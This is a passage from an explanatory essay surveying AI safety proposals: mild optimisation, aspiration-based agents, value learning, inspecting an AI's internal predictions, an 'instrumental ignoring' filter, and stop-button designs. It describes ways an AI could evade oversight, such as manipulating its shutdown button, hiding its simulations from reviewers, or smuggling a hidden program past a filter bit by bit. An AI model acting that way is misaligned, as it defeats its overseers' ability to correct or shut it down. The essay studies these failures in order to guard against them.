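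Hobson did not accept that learning moves an agent through the space of programs. He argued that in the simplest case the code stays as written and only the variables change, and that an AI does not have to start from nothing but can behave in sophisticated ways as soon as it is switched on. He asked whether the concern was a small change in the code or a small amount of extra observation. The commenter replied that making an observation is a move through the space of programs, at least until someone understands the system well enough to separate its fixed part from its varying part. When a child invents a strategy for picking up blocks and then reuses it, it is natural to say that the child's program has changed, even though the laws of physics governing the child have not. The thread ends with the commenter's remark that Hobson's definition considers only a program's inputs and outputs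 and ignores how it works inside.

Hobson's question does much to settle the disagreement. If some observation would change the goal in the slot, that change is part of the program's input-output behaviour, so the odds ratio already covers it, as it does for the dormant AIXI. But the definition does not cover changes from outside, such as an edit by a programmer or further training. This omission is serious for neural networks, because training leaves the code fixed but changes the numerical weights, which contain nearly everything the network has learned. A network that passed the test would need retesting after the next update.

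Christiano's own answer to the X-and-only-X problem does involve looking inside the program. A smarter agent would oversee a weaker one, and would understand its thinking well enough to tell when it has optimised an action for an undesirable Y. Developers would then look for situations in which the agent is especially likely to behave badly, or try to prove that it won't. Christiano called both steps hard, but saw no reason yet to be very pessimistic about either.

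### Where mild optimisation stands

Even a perfect X-and-only-X optimiser can be dangerous if X is slightly wrong. Mild optimisation is meant for this case, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) helps to show when it is needed. The paper includes a short proof that a maximiser is nearly harmless if its measure of value differs from the human one by at most ε for every available policy. The best policy by human standards scores at most ε lower on the machine's measure, and the policy the machine chooses scores at least as high on that measure. Switching back to the human measure lowers the chosen policy's score by at most another ε, so the total loss is at most 2ε.

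The difficulty is that ε has to cover every policy, including those that only a strong search would find. An error that is small on tested examples may be much larger on those policies. In the car example, the machine's utility matches the owner's exactly on all three harmless policies, so testing only those would suggest that ε is 0, but the two utilities differ by 5 on the break-in.

The harm from optimising harder depends on how the errors are distributed. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), named after the rule that a measure stops being reliable once people optimise for it, discusses the average true value of the options in the top fraction by measured value, which is also what a quantilizer gets on average when it draws from that fraction. If extreme true values are more common than extreme errors, selecting harder keeps helping. As extreme errors become more common, selecting harder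 stops helping and eventually lowers the true value, because more of the top options are there because of large errors. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) also treats optimisation strength as an adjustable number, in a model where the agent's values need only pass some test of similarity to human values.

Aspiration-based agents are an alternative to quantilizers. Jobst Heitzig and colleagues introduced them informally in a series of LessWrong posts in April 2024, and *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024) develops a version that handles several measures at once. The designer specifies a target set for the measures' expected totals, such as a probability of a pink car between 0.90 and 0.95. The agent uses separate performance and safety criteria to choose among the policies that meet this target. It never combines the measures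 into one number, so it has no single score to maximise.

An upper limit excludes a plain break-in, which comes to 0.99, but still allows a policy of breaking in with probability 0.95 and otherwise doing nothing, which comes to about 0.94. A second target that keeps damage to the neighbour near zero would exclude that policy, but someone has to anticipate the damage to set that target. The agent's safety criteria might also lead it to choose a harmless policy, so much of the protection depends on how good those criteria are.

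All these designs assume that the designer decides how the agent selects its actions. In a large language model, training determines this. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) used simplified tasks based on principles from biology and economics to test whether language models also show the runaway optimisation that people had long feared from reinforcement learning, which trains agents by reward. In a summary on LessWrong, Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta report that they clearly do, and call this strange. The aim of a follow-up project is to find out when and why models that start out balancing several limited goals end up maximising a single one without limit.

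## Taking values from humans and from models of humans

The designs so far assume someone has already written a utility function. If nobody can write a good one, the AI has to get its goal from people in some other way. Hobson discusses how it might do this mostly in short comments from 2022 and later, many of them replies to other people's schemes.

The simplest way for an AI to take values from humans is to do exactly what they type. Hobson wrote in 2025 that an empty Python terminal is in a sense already a *corrigible* AI, meaning one that accepts correction, because it does whatever people tell it to do in Python. Hobson felt that this left something out but found it hard to say what. An earlier comment on the EA Forum, a site about effective altruism, suggests one answer. Someone who walks everywhere in worn-out shoes might ask an AI for new ones when it could have provided a car, so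 a narrow request limits how much the AI can help. An AI that pursued whatever people value would not have this limit. Hobson describes a benevolent AI that decides freedom is one of humanity's top values and so tries to improve the world while keeping people free. However, checking whether an AI has understood freedom is much harder than checking whether it provided the shoes someone asked for.

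Another question is whose values such an AI should use. In one thread, someone had argued that locking in a modern society's values would be a tragedy, just as it would have been for the Romans to lock in theirs. Hobson replied that the Roman example proves nothing, because the Romans would have judged the result by Roman values. Even if morality drifted at random, people looking back would see it getting closer to their own.

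Hobson's "crazy idea" was to let an AI exert influence only through channels that humans built for that purpose. This takes something more modest from people, their intentions for particular machines. Hobson thought its bigger flaw was that channels can combine. One person might connect an AI to the internet and another might connect a DNA printer, which together would give the AI a route to biology that neither person wanted or knew about.

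### Simulated researchers and predicted papers

Hobson also responded to a proposal to put *uploads*, digital copies of human minds, into a simulation where they could spend thousands of subjective years on AI safety research. Hobson objected that if the simulation is perfectly realistic, the simulated humans might build an unfriendly superintelligence for much the same reasons that real humans might. Extra time would not remove this danger, because it would also give them longer to build one.

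A less demanding version uses a language model to predict what researchers would write. The commenter Razied discussed a system that combines a language model with a theorem prover, and worried about how to get it to produce a paper on AI alignment. A model given 2023 as the date should predict that nobody has solved the problem. If the prompt is presented as an excerpt from a 2045 textbook, the model might infer that AIs will be writing the textbooks by then, and predict what a misaligned AI would write.

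On the first worry, Hobson pointed out that a model with a 50% chance of producing such a paper loses at most one bit of predictive accuracy each time the prompt appears in training without a solution after it. Training therefore does little to discourage the answer if such prompts are rare. On the second, Hobson thought a model that generalises well might treat anything presented as coming from the future as fiction, and so could write a plausible paper with no working solution. Hobson advised asking for a formal proof as well as a readable one, and having a person read the formal theorem. A computer can check the proof, but someone still has to judge whether the theorem describes a safe AI.

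Imitation has a related problem. Hobson imagines GPT-n, a hypothetical later version of the GPT language models, learning from text by clever people, evil people and people who speak in riddles. It combines these into a cartoon villain with an IQ of 200, who describes an evil plot entirely through references to obscure sources. A human reader might find nothing wrong with the text. If the model produced a terabyte of reasoning a minute, people could only search the output for suspicious words or give it to another AI.

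### A near copy of a human mind

*Anthropomorphic AI and Sandboxed Virtual Universes* goes beyond imitation and proposes AIs that rationally believe they are human. Hobson argues on the EA Forum that such approaches have two problems: the human mind is complicated and poorly understood, and "Safety degrades fast with respect to errors."

Suppose the builders come very close, but their AI would not seem out of place in a mental institution. It produces paranoid conspiracy theories millions of times faster than any person could. As they make it smarter, the theories become more plausible. Eventually it is sane enough to do useful AI research, but its alignment plan is still completely insane. Hobson concludes that the AI has to think like a rational, clever and ethical human, not just like any human. Human institutions have some protection against people who fall short of this. An AI lab can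 dismiss the occasional deranged employee, and a team can stop any one member from seizing power.

One answer is that the match need not be perfect. Children never share their parents' goals exactly, and the result is usually good enough. But the protection Hobson describes is that a child grows up among people who are at least as capable and can intervene. A team of AIs offers less of this protection if they all have the same flaw. For a different scheme, in which a randomly chosen model writes each piece of a text, Hobson recommended giving the models different starting weights, layer sizes and training data, and isolating them from one another. Doing the same here would make shared flaws less likely, but it would not help with flaws that come from a shared misunderstanding of the human mind.

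A stronger reply is that there may be no alternative. *Alignment as uploading with more steps* (2025) hypothesizes that it is very hard to build an agent that is smarter than a person and aligned to her without building it around an emulation of her. For example, an AI trained to learn her goals while working with her would rely on an increasingly sophisticated model of her. If this is right, the errors Hobson worries about also threaten designs that aren't meant to copy a human. But those errors would be no less dangerous, and the same post suggests that an emulation's alignment to the original person would usually break down eventually.

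The argument also counts against the simulated researchers. A perfect simulation of a person repeats human mistakes, and a slightly faulty one may be insane as well. The argument matters less for a predicted paper, because people can reject a bad proof before acting on it. The channel idea requires a correct account of what people meant their machines to do, but not a copy of a mind.

### Looking inside the AI's own simulation

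An AI that plans well has to predict what its plans will do, so people might inspect the prediction and switch the AI off if they see something terrible. In a 2025 comment, Hobson agreed that before an AI does competent harm, a fairly detailed simulation of the result will probably exist inside it. But the AI may already have done something to stop people from reading the simulation, or may consider far too many possible actions for them to review. People may also fail to understand it.

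Hobson thinks people could miss harm even under ideal conditions. Suppose a magic computer simulates the world from the laws of quantum field theory, and reviewers in virtual reality can place a camera and microphone anywhere they like. Subtle, indirect harm could still escape them because the world is too big to watch all of it. A thousand reviewers working 2,000 hours each could watch two million hours in a year, but eight billion people live through roughly 4,000 times that much every hour. Software could search the rest, but somebody would have to tell it what harm looks like or trust another AI to recognize it.

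Looking at the simulated future is also risky. If it contains an idea that is dangerous to know, anyone who sees that idea brings it into the present. The whole AI might also be one encrypted calculation that nobody can read, which is the opposite extreme from the magic computer.

### An AI that ignores instrumental goals

An AI that did little damage with a wrong goal would be useful if nobody can be sure of having chosen the right one. In *Instrumental ignoring AI, Dumb but not useless* (2022), Hobson tries to design such an AI using another filter on behaviour, and introduces it as "yet another unworkable agent design that uses infinite compute".

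The scheme targets *instrumental* goals such as money or survival, which are useful for almost any final goal. They make an AI predictable, since an observer can guess that it will seek money without knowing what it wants the money for. Hobson's rule is that anyone who is clueless about the AI's utility function must be equally clueless about its actions.

The designer first gives each possible utility function *u* a probability *g*(*u*) and each action *a* a probability *h*(*a*). Let *f*(*a* | *o*, *u*) be the probability that the AI takes action *a* when it observes *o* and has utility function *u*. The AI then maximises expected utility subject to the condition that, for every action and observation,

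the sum over *u* of *g*(*u*) × *f*(*a* | *o*, *u*) = *h*(*a*).

Suppose the AI's goal is equally likely to be making paperclips or making staples. It can seize a factory, make paperclips by hand or make staples by hand, and *h* is one third for each action. Seizing the factory is worth 10 under either goal. Making the right product by hand is worth 4, and making the wrong one is worth nothing. An ordinary maximiser always seizes the factory. Hobson's AI can do so only a third of the time on average, whatever it observes. Its best permitted policy is to seize the factory with probability 1/3 under either goal and otherwise make the right product by hand.

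Hobson expects the scheme to be safe because a randomly chosen utility function would give a safely random output, so people only need to choose better than at random. The condition also limits how far any one goal can shift the AI's behaviour. No term in the sum can exceed the total, so *f*(*a* | *o*, *u*) is at most *h*(*a*)/*g*(*u*). This is the quantilizer's guarantee with *g*(*u*) in place of *q*. Hobson describes it as getting out at most as many bits of optimisation as the bits of selection that went into the utility function. But a goal detailed enough to describe what people want might have a probability of one in a billion or less, and the AI could then take a one-in-a-billion action with certainty and stay within the limit.

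The filter also resembles the one on the secret-keeping AI, with everything the AI observes as the secret. An outsider learns nothing about the observations from a single action unless they know the goal, in which case they may learn a lot, much as knowing the coin flip revealed the hidden bit in the XOR trick.

Hobson found a flaw that appears when people call the AI repeatedly with the same goal. Suppose each call outputs one bit. Over millions of calls, an AI with the paperclip goal could write out the code of a paperclip maximiser, if an AI with the staple goal would have written the opposite bit each time. To someone who doesn't know the goal, each bit is then equally likely to be 0 or 1, so every call passes. Hobson suspected that something like timeless decision theory, in which an agent chooses as if for all copies of itself, might fix this.

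A commenter suggested applying the condition to whole policies instead of single actions. That works in this example if *h* treats every complete output as equally likely. With two equally likely goals, choosing one can at most double the probability of any output, so a particular 10,000-bit program has a probability of at most 2⁻⁹⁹⁹⁹. However, people then get only one bit of influence over the entire run.

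The same commenter objected that the AI's behaviour depends on the scale of the utility functions. In the factory example, doubling all the paperclip values does not change what a paperclip maximiser prefers. But under the best permitted arrangement, the AI now seizes the factory with probability 2/3 if its goal is paperclips and never if its goal is staples. The designer has to put all the goals on a common scale, which the commenter compared to a bargaining problem.

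Another reply called the design close to "sponge alignment", meaning that it might be safe only because it does nothing useful. Hobson agreed that this version was dumb but said it still exerted some optimisation pressure, and a further reply noted that it could choose between two plans. The post suggests one way to make it more useful, which is to give a robot fixed commands for walking and picking things up and have the AI choose only among those commands. A random goal would then make the robot walk to random places and pick up random objects instead of thrashing on the floor.

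### A button that changes the goal

A person can also correct a wrong goal later by pressing a button that switches the AI from one utility function to another. Arbital's *Utility indifference* calls this the most basic form of learning values from observation. The AI should keep the button working, but should not try to prevent or cause a press. In September 2023, Hobson asked LessWrong readers what was wrong with one approach to this "utility switch button problem".

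In a comment calling a stop-button approach "irreparably flawed", Hobson gives a counterexample that applies widely. There is a 50% chance that someone will press the button, and a bet pays out paperclips or staples depending on a coin flip. Suppose the AI should want paperclips if nobody presses the button and staples if somebody does. In one scenario, the AI can build a device that sets the coin to match the button, so people get what they chose. In the other, the device sets the button to match the coin, which takes the choice away from them. Either way, there is a 50% chance of an unpressed button and paperclips, and a 50% chance of a pressed button and staples. Hobson points out that the two scenarios have the same actions, probabilities and utilities, so a rule based only on those cannot permit one and forbid the other.

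*Stop buttons and causal graphs* describes an AI that believes its stop button has a 50% chance of being pressed, whatever it does. The AI therefore has no reason to break the button or go out of its way to press it, and it will use a small amount of resources to repair a faulty circuit breaker so that the button works. It might still step on the button by accident. Hobson later edited the post to call the design obsolete, because the AI would make bad bets about the button. For instance, if the real chance of a press is 2%, an AI that believes it is 50% will stake one unit to win three on a press, and lose 0.92 units on average.

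*A Shutdown Problem Proposal* divides the AI into two subagents that have to agree on what to do. One plans as if nobody will press the shutdown button, and the other as if somebody will. Hobson tested the idea on three equally likely cases: someone presses the button (A), nobody does (B), or the AI gets control of it (C). Both subagents score 0 in A and B. In C, the first scores 6 and the second −6.

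| What the AI does in case C | First subagent's average if the button is not pressed | Second subagent's average if it is pressed |
|---|---|---|
| Presses the button | 0 | −3 |
| Leaves it alone | 3 | 0 |

Both subagents prefer to leave the button alone, so they agree on a plan that manipulates it. The second subagent still loses 6 in case C, but its calculation no longer includes that case. A commenter on the proposal raised a similar worry about an earlier design that assigned zero probability to the button being pressed. Such an AI might arrange for the button to be pressed if it had bad luck, and so believe that bad luck had become less likely.

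The LessWrong user johnswentworth answered that Hobson had used the wrong calculation. Hobson's averages cover only the cases where the button ends up in a given state, so the AI can change an average by changing which cases count. The proposal instead has each subagent imagine that the button's state is fixed from outside, whatever else happens, so neither expects to gain by controlling it. Hobson accepted the correction, and the only flaw he could see in that version was in the subagents' beliefs about the button. One is certain that somebody will press it and the other that nobody will, so the AI cannot give a coherent probability of a press. Since both believe that the button's state has no cause, neither has any incentive to let humans reach it.
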